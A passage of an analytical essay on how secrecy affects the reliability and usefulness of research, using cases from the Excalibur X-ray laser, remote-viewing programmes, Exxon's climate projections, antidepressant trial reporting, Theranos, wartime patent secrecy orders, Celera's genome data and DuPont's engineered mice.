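In 2007, an outsider judging the NSA by its record would probably have trusted it. People had been suspicious of the S-boxes in DES, but the NSA had been protecting users. It had also been right to withdraw SHA-0, though it gave no explanation. Dual_EC looked much like DES, since both were government standards with unexplained numbers in a public design. However, replacing those numbers with randomly chosen ones would have weakened DES but made Dual_EC safe.

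IBM couldn't explain its DES S-boxes without revealing a powerful attack, but the NSA could have generated its points by a public random procedure that anyone could repeat, without revealing any secret technique. Its failure to do so didn't prove there was a back door, since the NSA might simply have been careless. But when a group could easily clear itself and doesn't, readers have much better grounds for suspicion than they had with DES.

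## Secret weapons and intelligence research after it was revealed

Anyone with a computer can try to break a published cipher, but outsiders can't repeat an underground nuclear test. Once a secret weapons programme is revealed, they therefore have to judge it mostly from letters, audits and the memories of people who quarrelled over it. Two American programmes left enough of this material to show how weak claims can survive for years under classification. One tried to build a laser powered by a nuclear bomb, and the other to spy on the Soviet Union by psychic means.

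### The Excalibur laser

In the late 1970s, physicists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which designs nuclear weapons, began work on Excalibur. It was to be a bomb surrounded by up to 50 thin rods, each aimed at a different Soviet missile. When the bomb exploded in space, its X-rays would excite the atoms in the rods. Each rod would then fire an intense X-ray beam along its length just before the explosion destroyed it.

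An underground test in November 1980 seemed to show such a laser could work. Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped invent the hydrogen bomb, began promoting the idea in Washington. In March 1983, President Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan to defend the country against nuclear missiles. Historians disagree about how much Teller influenced him.

The secrecy was patchy. In 1981 *Aviation Week* printed a leaked account of the test, with impressive figures for the laser's power. This was enough for outsiders to criticise the design. Hecht recalls in *The History of the X-ray Laser* that they asked, for example, how anyone could aim 50 rods like uncooked spaghetti at 50 moving targets. But they couldn't check the figures, because they didn't know how Livermore had measured the beam.

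The error was in the measurement. The beam lasted only billionths of a second, next to a nuclear explosion, so the physicists measured it indirectly. They put beryllium reflectors in its path, recorded how brightly these shone, and calculated the beam's power from the brightness.

This works only if all the light comes from the beam. But the explosion also heated the reflectors, and oxygen in them glowed. The instruments recorded the sum

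$$\text{reading} = \text{reflected beam} + \text{glow},$$

and the physicists treated the whole reading as beam. Suppose the reading is 100 units. If there is no glow, the beam accounts for all 100, but if the glow is 90, the beam accounts for only 10. To tell these cases apart, the physicists would have had to measure separately how much a heated reflector glows without a laser. They hadn't done this.

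George Maenchen, a Livermore scientist, pointed out the problem in a memo soon after a test in December 1983. In August 1984, scientists at Los Alamos, the rival weapons laboratory, measured an X-ray laser by a different method and saw little or no sign of a beam. They later found the same fault in Livermore's March 1985 test and confirmed it by adding the missing calibration to a test of their own. Livermore replaced the reflectors with hydrogen gas for its next test, in December 1985. The beam had at most a tenth of the predicted output.

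Members of Congress had asked the Pentagon to postpone that test until someone fixed the instruments. The Pentagon saw no reason to wait, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congressmen’s Effort to Delay Laser Test Rejected by Pentagon*.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, then investigated. GAO's *SDI Program* (1986) agreed that the power measurements had been inaccurate but denied that the instruments had a "design flaw." GAO said it could not explain the basis for this conclusion in an unclassified document. It also found that Livermore had briefed SDI officials on its results in June 1985 and gave them corrected results in July. Maenchen had written his memo more than a year earlier.

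It still isn't clear how well the laser worked. All the critics GAO interviewed accepted that the tests had produced some laser light, but other accounts describe later reviews that found no conclusive evidence of any. Soviet scientists reported in 1997 that they had made X-ray lasers with nuclear explosions ten years earlier, which makes the American claim more plausible. Hecht thinks Livermore can reasonably claim the first X-ray laser but may never publish the results openly.

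An earlier claim to the same invention was dropped much sooner. In 1972, physicists at the University of Utah published evidence of an X-ray laser made with copper sulphate and unflavoured gelatin. Other laboratories tried to reproduce it, failed, and soon forgot about it. Openness made the claim easier to check, but so did the simple materials. Few laboratories could have repeated Livermore's experiment, even with full instructions.

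### Teller's letters and Woodruff's replies

On 22 December 1983, six days after the test that prompted Maenchen's memo, Teller wrote to George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser. He said the results were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the laser was ready for engineering. Roy Woodruff, who directed weapons design at Livermore, thought this was wrong and drafted a correction. Roger Batzel, the laboratory's director, preferred that Woodruff not send it, so he didn't.

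A year later, Teller wrote to Paul Nitze, the chief arms negotiator, and Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, about a far brighter version called Super-Excalibur. He told Nitze that a single device "the size of an executive desk" could potentially shoot down every land-based Soviet missile in its view. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988) notes that nobody had yet tested the concept in a nuclear explosion. Woodruff drafted another letter, calling such a weapon "Not impossible, but very unlikely." Batzel again preferred that he not send it, partly because it discussed budgets.

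Woodruff spent about two hours with Nitze and went through Teller's letter in detail, but left nothing in writing. He never reached McFarlane and couldn't get a meeting with CIA director William Casey, whom Teller's colleague Lowell Wood had briefed in April 1985 using the uncorrected test results. Woodruff resigned from his post that October. Newspapers reported his complaint two years later, and a congressman asked GAO to investigate.

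GAO found that Woodruff and other managers had said many of the things he objected to. For example, three weeks after Teller's letter to Keyworth, Woodruff sent Keyworth and others a memo describing two of the three measurements as "in excellent quantitative agreement with predictions." But he added that nobody could judge the laser's potential as a weapon without more experiments.

This weakens Woodruff's complaint, but it doesn't show that Teller was right. GAO compared Teller's statements with the laboratory's official ones without checking the accuracy of either. If the managers were also too optimistic, Teller would look reasonable by comparison. Scientists who knew the programme disagreed when GAO asked them how accurate the disputed statements were. The desk-sized weapon is easier to judge, because Batzel told Congress in 1986 that no data supported it, although he later pointed out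 that none refuted it either.

A separate inquiry for the Energy Department reported that the officials who heard from Teller and Wood didn't feel misled. That is only mildly reassuring, because people who have been successfully misled don't realize it. Batzel made a better point, that Keyworth was a physicist who knew Teller was a "technical optimist" and could allow for it, but Nitze and Casey weren't physicists.

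A congressman called GAO's report biased and demanded that GAO retract it. GAO refused, according to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs*. A week after GAO's findings appeared, the Los Angeles Times' *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public* reported that the energy secretary had told weapons scientists to keep their disagreements out of public view.

By then Excalibur was losing support anyway. The American Physical Society had persuaded the government to let a panel of physicists see classified material on Excalibur and other beam weapons. The panel published a 424-page report in April 1987. According to The Scientist's *APS*, the panel concluded that the technology would have to improve by factors of between 100 and 1 million or more. The government stopped developing Excalibur as a weapon in 1988, though tests of X-ray lasers continued until the United States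 gave up nuclear testing in 1992.

### Two decades of psychic spying

In 1972, the CIA began paying for experiments on *remote viewing*, the supposed ability to describe a distant place or a hidden picture by psychic means. The Army and the Defense Intelligence Agency later took over the work, which was eventually code-named Star Gate. It cost about $20 million in all. Contractors in California ran the experiments, while a small military unit tried to answer questions from intelligence agencies, such as what was inside a Soviet building.

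The contractors published some of their early experiments, and two psychologists in New Zealand, David Marks and Richard Kammann, found a flaw in them. A viewer would describe several places on different days, and a judge would then match the transcripts to the places. But some transcripts contained clues to their order, such as a remark about the previous day's target. A judge who knew the order of the places could use these clues to match them, even if the viewer had no psychic ability. Outside researchers couldn't check the experiments that stayed classified for flaws like this.

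In 1995, Congress wanted the CIA to take the programme back, and the CIA asked the American Institutes for Research, a non-profit, to evaluate it first. The institute hired two people to review the laboratory work. Jessica Utts, a statistician at the University of California, Davis, had worked with the programme's researchers. Ray Hyman, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, had criticised research on psychic powers for decades.

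They concentrated on the most recent experiments. In a typical one, a viewer described a hidden photograph, and a judge who didn't know which it was ranked five photographs by how well they fitted the description. By luck alone, the right one would have an average rank of 3. Utts thought the effect was between what social scientists call small and medium, conventionally 0.2 and 0.5 standard deviations. Ranks from 1 to 5 have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the right photograph would have had an average rank somewhere between

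$$3 - 0.5\sqrt{2} \approx 2.3 \quad \text{and} \quad 3 - 0.2\sqrt{2} \approx 2.7.$$

Even the smaller effect, if it persisted over 400 trials, would occur by chance only about once in 30,000 such series.

Utts and Hyman agreed that luck didn't explain the results and that the recent experiments were better designed than the early ones. Hyman admitted that he couldn't point to an obvious flaw. Utts concluded that, by the standards of any other science, researchers had established that psychic functioning exists. She saw little point in more experiments designed only to prove it.

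Hyman didn't think ruling out luck was enough. Earlier experiments on psychic powers had also looked sound until someone discovered what was wrong with them, and there had been little time to examine these. He was also worried that the programme's own director had done the judging. He wanted independent laboratories to get the same results first. Hyman's view is more convincing, because a hidden flaw in a procedure can produce a small, steady effect for as long as people use the procedure.

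He blamed secrecy for some of this uncertainty, because it had kept other scientists from scrutinising and repeating the work. Secrecy either delayed one of the most surprising discoveries in history, if remote viewing was real, or helped keep a mistake going for two decades.

The institute could judge the intelligence value without settling that argument. It found that no agency had ever used remote viewing to guide an operation. The viewers' reports were vague and needed a lot of interpretation, and in some famous successes the viewers may have known more beforehand than people realised. Laboratory success would not have helped much, because a laboratory judge chooses among five photographs, one of which is correct, and an intelligence analyst has no such list. The institute advised against continuing, and the CIA closed the programme.

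This evaluation took a few months. The government could have commissioned one like it much earlier, with cleared reviewers if necessary.

### The weapon of openness

Arthur Kantrowitz, an engineering professor at Dartmouth College, thought we should expect cases like these. *The Weapon of Openness* (Kantrowitz, 1989) takes its title from the physicist Niels Bohr, who had called openness the best weapon of a democracy. Its argument, which concerns military technology in a long peacetime rivalry, is roughly as follows.

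1. Large technical advances depend on trying unexpected ideas and eliminating errors.
2. New ideas seldom win inside a hierarchy. Their inventors usually have to persuade people outside it first, and secrecy makes this much harder.
3. Powerful people "cherish" some errors, because their budgets or reputations depend on them. In open science, critics attack these errors in journals and at meetings. In a secret project the dispute becomes political, and the stronger side wins.
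4. Secrecy also lets people hide waste and failure. Others see that this works and is safe, so they copy it, and the organisation gets worse over time.
5. An open society's rivals learn from what it publishes, but it gains more from openness than they do. It therefore ends up stronger than it would have been with more secrecy.

Kantrowitz made an exception for emergencies, arguing that a new wartime organisation can use secrecy well for a few years because its staff bring good habits with them and corruption takes time to spread. Otherwise, he wanted governments to fund open research alongside their secret programmes, done without access to the secrets, so that the public would have some independent knowledge to argue from. He also warned that scientists, including himself, were biased towards openness because they owed their careers to publishing.

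Excalibur fits the third premise well. Maenchen and the scientists at Los Alamos had found an ordinary mistake in an instrument, but by then Livermore's funding and reputation depended on the result. Whether Woodruff could correct Teller in writing depended on what Batzel preferred. Excalibur isn't an independent test of the premise, though, because Kantrowitz had SDI in mind when he wrote the essay.

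The case also shows that some criticism survives secrecy. Everyone who found the error had a security clearance, and competition between two laboratories provided some of the scrutiny that journals provide elsewhere. Secrecy's larger effect was to keep the criticism from spreading. Teller's optimism reached the White House and the press published the leaked power figures, while most of the evidence against them stayed classified. When the later tests went badly, Teller said that they had really succeeded and that secrecy prevented him from explaining how.

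The remote viewing research supports the point about lost criticism but counts against the fourth premise. After two decades of secrecy, both reviewers thought the experiments had improved. Public criticism of the early work may have led to some of that improvement, but one wouldn't expect an organisation in decay to improve.

Neither case establishes that secrecy made the United States weaker than its rival. The remote-viewing programme cost less than $1 million a year on average, which is not much for research that was unlikely to succeed. Excalibur cost far more, but the Soviet Union also spent money on a programme of its own, which Soviet scientists later wrote had set out to test the claims in *Aviation Week*. Hecht suspects that Teller and Wood had several reasons for their optimism, and that one may have been to frighten the Soviets. If so, the exaggeration may have been useful, and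 open criticism would have undermined its effect.

Secrecy also misled the Americans about the Soviets. Supporters of Excalibur noticed that Soviet scientists had stopped publishing on X-ray lasers in 1977, and argued that they must have started a secret weapons programme. According to the Soviet scientists, their work on bomb-powered lasers began only after the American leak of 1981.

### Lewis's reply, and the Manhattan Project

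Gregory Lewis, a biosecurity researcher, accepted that secrecy makes mistakes and corruption more likely but rejected Kantrowitz's conclusion. He argued that listing the harms of secrecy doesn't show how much secrecy is best, just as people can think of many ways psychiatric detention might go wrong and still want some of it.

Lewis mainly doubted that secret organisations get steadily worse. If the harms of secrecy stay roughly constant, a government can weigh them against the benefits and may reasonably accept them indefinitely. The NSA and the big defence contractors have worked in secret for decades, and he saw no sign that they were much worse in the 1980s than in the 1950s. He also gave examples of successful secrecy, including a codebreaking attack that American cryptographers knew about long before anyone published it, and nuclear physicists holding back publications before the atomic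 bomb.

The survival of these organisations is weak evidence that they work well, because governments pay for them and can't easily tell how well they are doing. The remote-viewing programme also lasted more than 20 years. But Lewis is right that Kantrowitz has to show the decline, and the essay offers very little evidence. Companies are also a problem for Kantrowitz, since they develop most of their products in secret and often do it well. But they eventually have to sell those products to customers, who notice if they don't work.

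The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the most famous success of secret research. J. Robert Oppenheimer announced the first formal secrecy rules at its Los Alamos laboratory in November 1943, and *Secrecy versus Openness* quotes his promise to make them "as little burdensome as possible." General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted people to know only what their own jobs required, but Oppenheimer held regular meetings where the scientific staff heard about the whole bomb and argued over it.

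This internal openness helped when the laboratory's main plan for plutonium failed. The scientists had meant to fire one piece of plutonium into another, as in a gun. In 1944, Emilio Segrè's group found that reactor-made plutonium released too many stray neutrons, which would make the bomb fizzle before the pieces fully met. Within months, Oppenheimer gave up the plutonium gun and reorganised the laboratory around implosion, a much harder design that squeezes the plutonium from all sides.

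The rules were stricter at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where workers enriched uranium without knowing what it was for. When Segrè visited, he found that they were storing it in ways that could have started a chain reaction, a danger they couldn't have spotted because nobody had told them about it.

So a secret project can correct even a major error if enough capable people inside know what is going on and its leaders want to hear from them. Los Alamos also had a deadline and a test that was hard to misread, because people could see whether the bomb exploded. Livermore's physicists had to infer success from the brightness of a reflector.

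Kantrowitz's wartime exception covers the Manhattan Project, which lasted only a few years and recruited people from open universities. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test, because one can attribute every quick success to good habits and every later failure to decay. The theory would be less plausible if organisations that had been secret for decades often did excellent work. By the time its staff invented public-key cryptography, GCHQ had a secret history going back to 1919, though it then made little use of the invention.

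### Why nobody can count the successes

Counting how many of the secret programmes we know about worked cannot settle the argument, because successes and failures become public at different rates. A government may hide a success for decades because it is still using it, and reveal a failure once there is nothing left to protect. It may also do the opposite, publicising its successes and hiding failures that would embarrass it. Woodruff's complaint became public because somebody leaked it, and the atomic bomb became public when the United States dropped one on Hiroshima.

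Write $s$ for the true share of secret projects that succeed and $v$ for the share of successes among those we know about. If successes become public with probability $r_S$ and failures with probability $r_F$, then

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \frac{v}{1-v} \times \frac{r_F}{r_S}.$$

Suppose half of the known projects succeeded. The true success rate is 9% if successes are ten times as likely as failures to become public, and 91% if failures are ten times as likely. Outsiders don't know the ratio, so the known cases are consistent with secret research nearly always failing or nearly always working. Finding more cases doesn't help unless we also learn how they became public.

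Lewis acknowledged that nobody can fully observe or fairly sample the relevant evidence, which limits his own examples as much as Kantrowitz's. A single case can still prove that a measurement error can survive for years in a secret programme, or that a secret laboratory can abandon its main design when the evidence is against it. To find out how often either happens, someone would need the full list of projects. A government could give that list to an auditor with the right clearances, who would pick finished projects at random, judge whether each had worked, and publish only the percentage that had.

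## Company research that came to light later: Exxon, drug trials and Theranos

Nobody has a full list of secret company research either, and outsiders learn about it mostly through leaks, lawsuits and inspections. In 2015, journalists uncovered internal documents showing that Exxon's scientists had been warning its executives about global warming since at least 1977. The company had spent years publicly stressing how uncertain the science was.

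### Exxon's climate projections

Some of the documents contained forecasts as well as warnings, so outsiders could check how good the science had been. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) collected all 16 known temperature projections that the company's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003, in seven internal memos and five peer-reviewed papers. Twelve came from models that the company's scientists had built or run, mostly with academics, and the other four came from outside research.

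"Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections" compared the warming per decade in each projection with the warming observed up to 2019. It counted a projection as accurate if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two included zero. Ten of the 16 projections met this criterion.

This test is hard on a model that gets the physics right but expects people to burn more fuel than they do. The authors therefore also compared warming with *radiative forcing*, the extra heating that greenhouse gases and other human influences cause, in watts per square metre. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.7 watts, so a temperature rise of $\Delta T$ from a forcing of $\Delta F$ implies a warming per doubling of

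$$3.7 \times \frac{\Delta T}{\Delta F}.$$

Suppose a model predicts 0.75°C of warming from 1.5 watts, and the world then warms by 0.5°C from 1 watt. The predicted warming is 50% too high, but both cases imply 1.85°C per doubling of CO2, so the model's physics was right. Twelve of the 16 projections passed this second test.

The published range of 63% to 83% comes from combining the two tests with two ways of counting. The low end, 63%, is 10 out of 16. If each graph or table counts once, however many emissions scenarios it shows, 10 out of 12 passed the first test, or 83%. The other two combinations each give 75%.

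A vague projection can easily pass the accuracy test, because almost any outcome falls within wide error bars. The study also gave each projection a skill score, which is 100% for a perfect forecast and zero for one no better than assuming that temperatures won't change. Exxon's projections averaged 67%, and 18 academic and government projections averaged 69%. A projection that Exxon circulated in 1982, in a briefing marked proprietary, narrowly failed the accuracy test but had a skill score of 82%.

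Supran and colleagues could score only public documents, and people looking for proof that Exxon knew about warming had more reason to publicise accurate forecasts than inaccurate ones. But Exxon has released documents too, and it would have had good reason to release a projection that showed little warming. It therefore seems unlikely that many inaccurate forecasts remain hidden.

The company's public statements were much less accurate. In 2015, its chief executive, Rex Tillerson, said the models weren't good enough to show what difference it would make if carbon dioxide reached 600 parts per million instead of 450. Exxon's 1982 projection put the difference at 1.3°C. In 2004, the company said scientific uncertainty still limited its ability to determine the human role in recent warming. Its own scientists had predicted that this role would become detectable around 2000, and the UN's climate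 panel had announced in 1995 that it already was detectable. Exxon's statements contradicted what its own scientists had told it, whereas Anthropic's public sentence about its research speed was at least consistent with its private estimate.

ExxonMobil has said that its critics falsely accuse it. Supran rejects this in *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023), a press release from PIK, the Potsdam climate institute where one of his co-authors works. Supran and Oreskes are not neutral, since both have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies, but anyone can repeat their calculations from the public documents.

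Exxon's best defence is that it published some of this work. The projection with the highest skill score, 99%, appeared in a peer-reviewed publication in 1985. An executive might also have honestly doubted his own scientists, because nobody in 1982 could know that their forecast would prove accurate. But he could still have told the public that they disagreed with him.

Exxon mainly hid what its executives had been told, and much less of the science. Academics studied the same climate and reached similar answers, so the public could learn about warming without seeing Exxon's memos. Outsiders have no such independent source for checking an AI company's claims about an unreleased model. The Exxon case is also a reason not to infer the quality of private research from public statements, or the reverse, because a company can have excellent scientists and still mislead people about what those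 scientists found.

### Antidepressants in the regulator's files

A nearly complete list of drug trials exists. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it means to use in its application, and specify in advance how it will analyse the results. It later submits the results with the raw data, and FDA statisticians check the analysis. So the company can't quietly leave out a disappointing trial, as it can when publishing in journals.

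*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) used these files to measure selective disclosure. Turner, a former FDA drug reviewer, and his colleagues took the agency's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants and searched for a journal article on each trial.

| FDA's verdict on the trial | Article agrees with the FDA | Article presents the trial as positive, against the FDA's verdict | No article |
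|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable (36 trials) | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read all the articles would have seen 51 trials, 48 of which (94%) looked positive. The FDA judged only 38 of the 74 trials (51%) positive.

Unpublished trials and misreported results both contributed to this gap. If every article had reported its trial as the FDA judged it, 37 of the 51 published trials, or 73%, would have been positive. Leaving trials out therefore raised the apparent success rate from 51% to 73%, and misreporting raised it to 94%.

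The same is true of how well the drugs seemed to work. Across all the FDA's data, patients on the drugs did better than patients on placebo by 0.31 standard deviations. For the published trials alone, the difference was 0.37 according to the FDA's data and 0.41 according to the articles. So more than half of the exaggeration would have remained even if every published article had been accurate.

The 11 misleading articles all reported trials that had failed on the main measure chosen in advance. The articles highlighted a more favourable result instead, and nine left out the main one altogether. Even a useless drug can produce a favourable result by chance. If researchers test one on ten independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, they have a 40% chance of getting at least one.

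When Turner and colleagues combined the trials of each drug, all 12 still beat placebo. The exaggeration is more serious for someone planning new research. A researcher who believes the published effect of 0.41 would plan for about 94 patients in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the true effect is 0.31, she needs about 164, and with only 94 her chance of detecting it falls to 57%. She might then wrongly conclude that the drug doesn't work.

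She could hardly have discovered the problem by reading more carefully. Researchers often look for missing trials by checking whether small published trials show larger benefits than big ones, since a small trial with disappointing results is easy to leave unpublished. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports no visible sign of this pattern in graphs of the published trials for any of the 12 drugs.

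The companies had given their data only to the FDA, but the public could get the agency's reviews of it. The reviews of the four newest drugs were on the FDA's website. For the other eight, Turner's team used paper copies that colleagues had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. The files didn't show why so many trials had gone unpublished. Companies may not have submitted them, or journals may have rejected them because editors found negative results uninteresting.

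### What registration changed

In 2004, a group of leading medical editors announced that their journals would publish only trials registered publicly in advance. A 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials and required companies to post basic results. Outsiders could now learn of a trial before anyone knew its results and, like Milgrom's buyer, notice if those results were missing.

*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA had again judged half of the 30 trials positive, and journals had reported all 15 accurately. Journals had also accurately reported seven of the other 15 (47%), compared with 11% for the older drugs. The published results exaggerated the newer drugs' effect by 0.05 standard deviations,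 compared with 0.10 for the older drugs, and by about zero for doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved.

Their list of trials includes some evidence that registration helped. All 22 trials listed with a registry number appeared in a journal, and six of the eight listed without one never did. But five of those six tested a single drug, vilazodone, so one company's habits may explain most of the pattern.

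Registration also didn't stop people from presenting results misleadingly. Two registered trials of desvenlafaxine each failed, but the only article on them reported a positive result after pooling their data and using a different statistical method. Readers who checked the registry could at least see that there had been two trials.

The 2022 paper concludes that the new rules probably played a major role, but acknowledges that lawsuits and bad publicity might have brought similar improvements anyway. The government has hardly enforced the law. Turner and colleagues report that it had left more than $5 billion in fines uncollected.

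### Theranos and stealth research

Theranos, a California start-up founded by Elizabeth Holmes, promised a full range of laboratory tests from a few drops of blood. Newspapers and business magazines covered it at length, but the company had not shown in a peer-reviewed journal that its devices worked.

In February 2015, John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor who studies the reliability of medical research, criticised this in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. He called it "stealth research" and warned that it creates "total ambiguity about what evidence can be trusted" (quoted in Wilson 2015, *JAMA Questions Theranos's Approach to Science*). He didn't say that the devices failed, since he had no data on them. He also objected to Holmes's idea that people should order as many tests as they like, partly because of the false alarms this would cause.

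Ioannidis later told The Stanford Daily that Theranos's lawyers had tried to persuade him to withdraw or soften his criticism.

Inspectors from the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which regulates American medical laboratories, visited the company's laboratory in Newark, California, that autumn. Parloff (2016) reports in *Theranos on the Ropes as Scathing Regulatory Report Is Made Public* that they found the company's devices had failed 29% of their quality checks in October 2014 and that Theranos had kept using them. According to BioSpace's *Federal Report Reveals Theranos Devices Often Failed Accuracy Requirements*, a testosterone test failed 87% of its checks in February 2015, the same month as Ioannidis's article.

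These were failures by the company's own standards. Erika Cheung, a former laboratory worker, testified at Holmes's trial that a device failed if its result was more than two standard deviations from the known value. A properly working device would fail about 5% of the time. *Startup Ethics* recounts her testimony that staff often dealt with failed checks by deleting data points as "outliers," although nobody had defined an outlier. If they also did this with the checks that the inspectors counted, the true failure rate was higher than 29%.

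Theranos didn't show the regulator much evidence either. In a letter proposing sanctions, CMS (2016) complained that the company had written "No patient impact is expected" about several faults without explaining how it knew. The company also left out some of the documents it cited. In one log, a quality test on a batch of material was dated four days before the batch arrived, and the reviewer hadn't noticed.

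CMS at first released only its general findings, including that one set of faults put patients in "immediate jeopardy." It told KQED that it would not release the full list until it had approved the company's plan to fix them. Becker's Hospital Review's *Federal inspection finds Theranos devices often failed its own quality tests* explains that CMS later published a redacted version because Theranos wanted to protect its trade secrets, but *The Wall Street Journal* already had an unredacted copy. Theranos admitted mistakes at the laboratory and said that it had hired a new director and suspended the affected tests.

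Trade secrets are a reason to hide how a device works, but not how accurate it is. In March 2016, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai published a comparison of Theranos's results with those of two large laboratory companies, and found that Theranos reported 1.6 times as many abnormal results. Theranos could have arranged a similar comparison before it started selling tests more than two years earlier.

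Many people had instead trusted Theranos because of its backers. Investors had valued the company at $9 billion, and the pharmacy chain Walgreens hosted 43 of Theranos's 45 blood collection centres. But such backing is evidence about a device only if the backers have tested it or seen good data. A partner can also stay with a company after losing confidence in it. Parloff writes that Walgreens would already have ended the partnership if its contract had allowed it, but a customer at a Theranos counter in Walgreens had no way of knowing this. In 2022, a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors.

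A company that publishes no research isn't necessarily another Theranos. In 2019, Stanford researchers looked at 47 health start-ups that had reached valuations above $1 billion. Healthcare Dive reports that 22 had no highly cited medical papers, and presumably most of those weren't frauds. *Voice is the New Blood*, an article about companies that try to diagnose illness from people's voices, cites a finding that publishing research makes no difference to a start-up's valuation. If that is right, investors, unlike Grossman's buyers, don't mark down companies that stay silent, so a start-up with good data has little financial reason to publish it.

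## What closed research costs later research: wartime patents, the genome and laboratory mice

A start-up that publishes no research also gives other scientists nothing to build on. This loss is hard to measure, because nobody can count the experiments people would have done with a result they never saw. Secret and open research usually differ in other ways too, such as how valuable they were to begin with, so comparing them doesn't help much. Economists have instead looked for cases where an outside event closed or opened one set of discoveries but not a similar set.

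### Eleven thousand secret patents

In July 1940, Congress let the US patent office order inventors to keep their inventions secret. An inventor who received an order couldn't appeal and couldn't tell anyone about the invention without permission. The penalties soon included up to two years in prison. The office issued about 11,200 orders during the war, for inventions such as radar, cipher equipment and synthetic rubber. On 30 November 1945, it cancelled nearly all the orders still in force.

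Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used these orders to measure how secrecy affects later invention. Officials had picked out important inventions, and later patents cited the secret ones more than one and a half times as often as a typical patent from the same field and year. Simply comparing secret patents with open ones would therefore make secrecy look helpful, so Gross also used filing dates. A secrecy order delayed an invention filed in 1940 or 1941 by about two and a half years on average, but one filed in 1945 hardly at all. If secrecy discourages later work, the early secret patents should have done worse than the late ones, relative to open patents of the same age and field.

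Gross found no such difference across all patents, only among those of inventors and firms without wartime research contracts. Their secret patents from 1940 were 6.5 percentage points less likely to receive any later citation than similar patents that officials had considered for secrecy but not made secret, while those from 1945 were 6.4 points more likely to receive one. The difference between the two years is about 13 points, or 14 in a version of the analysis that pools them with the contractors. Gross describes it as nearly 15%.

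The contractors could ask permission to share secret inventions, especially with military suppliers, so perhaps this limited sharing was enough to keep their work going. The inventors' citations of their own earlier patents didn't change either. This counts against the idea that the inventions from 1940 were worse, because their owners would then probably have built on them less too.

Most of the loss was in patents filed three or four years after the secret ones, and it shrank after that. So the secrecy orders seem to have prevented a round of follow-up inventions without permanently suppressing the original ideas.

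Secrecy also kept products off the market. Gross searched catalogues from Du Pont, the largest American chemical company, for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents turned up, but almost none of those from secret patents did in the 1944 and 1946 editions. By 1949 the difference had disappeared. Firms that had received many secrecy orders in one field were less likely to patent in it after the war, until at least 1960, and small firms reacted most strongly. Some may have continued the research but kept it secret, though Gross thinks large firms would then have reacted more than small ones.

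The orders did achieve their purpose. In Gross's shorter account of the study, new words from secret patents, such as "radar," became much more common in print only after the orders ended. The overall damage to American invention may also have been small, because the fields with the most secrecy grew quickly both before and after the war. But nobody knows how fast they would have grown without the secrecy.

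### Genes behind a contract

A much milder restriction had a clearer effect. Around 2000, the company Celera was racing the publicly funded Human Genome Project to sequence every human gene. The public project posted its data on an open website within 24 hours. Celera published its draft in 2001 and was the only source for 1,682 genes until the public project sequenced them again in 2002 or 2003.

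Celera let anyone look at these genes, and academics could use them for non-commercial research and publish the results. But users had to agree not to pass the data on, and anyone who wanted to develop a product had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies reportedly paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for access, even though they knew the data would be free by 2003.

*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2010) compared Celera's genes with others sequenced in the same year. From 2001 to 2009, scientists published an average of 1.2 papers on how each Celera gene affects traits or diseases, compared with 2.1 for each of the others. By 2009, laboratories offered diagnostic tests for 3% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the others.

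The contract can't explain all of this gap, because the public project had deliberately started with genes that doctors already cared about. After allowing for how much scientists had written about each gene before 2001, Williams concluded that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20% to 30%.

The best evidence comes from comparing Celera's genes with each other. The public project freed 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and earlier papers suggest the two groups had been about equally promising. Scientists were soon publishing at about the same rate on both. But years later they still knew less about the second group, and the gap was about the size one would expect if the extra year of restriction had set research back by a year and scientists had never caught up.

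Celera's contract did this much harm even though its terms were generous. One scientist told Williams she wasn't sure whether they let her share the data with her own graduate students. A company with an idea for a new test had to describe it to Celera to get a licence, and Celera was developing tests too.

Williams points out that some researchers may have switched to other genes, in which case total research fell by less than 20% to 30%. The study also doesn't show that the world would have been better off without Celera, whose competition may have sped up the public project.

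Patents on genes seem to have done less harm than Celera's contract. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, used records of successful and unsuccessful patent applications and found that, on average, gene patents had no important effect on later research or commercial investment. A patent restricts the use of an invention but also puts it on the public record. Celera's sequences were open to view as well, so disclosure alone may not explain the difference. Perhaps it mattered that scientists could read a patent without first signing anything.

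### Mice that more people could use

The third case went the other way, from closed to open. DuPont controlled patents on two ways of engineering laboratory mice. One, called Cre-lox, lets scientists switch off a gene in a chosen tissue, and the other produces cancer-prone mice, known as Onco mice. DuPont restricted how academics could use both kinds and claimed rights over what they discovered. In the late 1990s, it signed two agreements with the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research. Academics could now use the mice for free, DuPont gave up its claims on their discoveries, and a non-profit laboratory supplied the animals.

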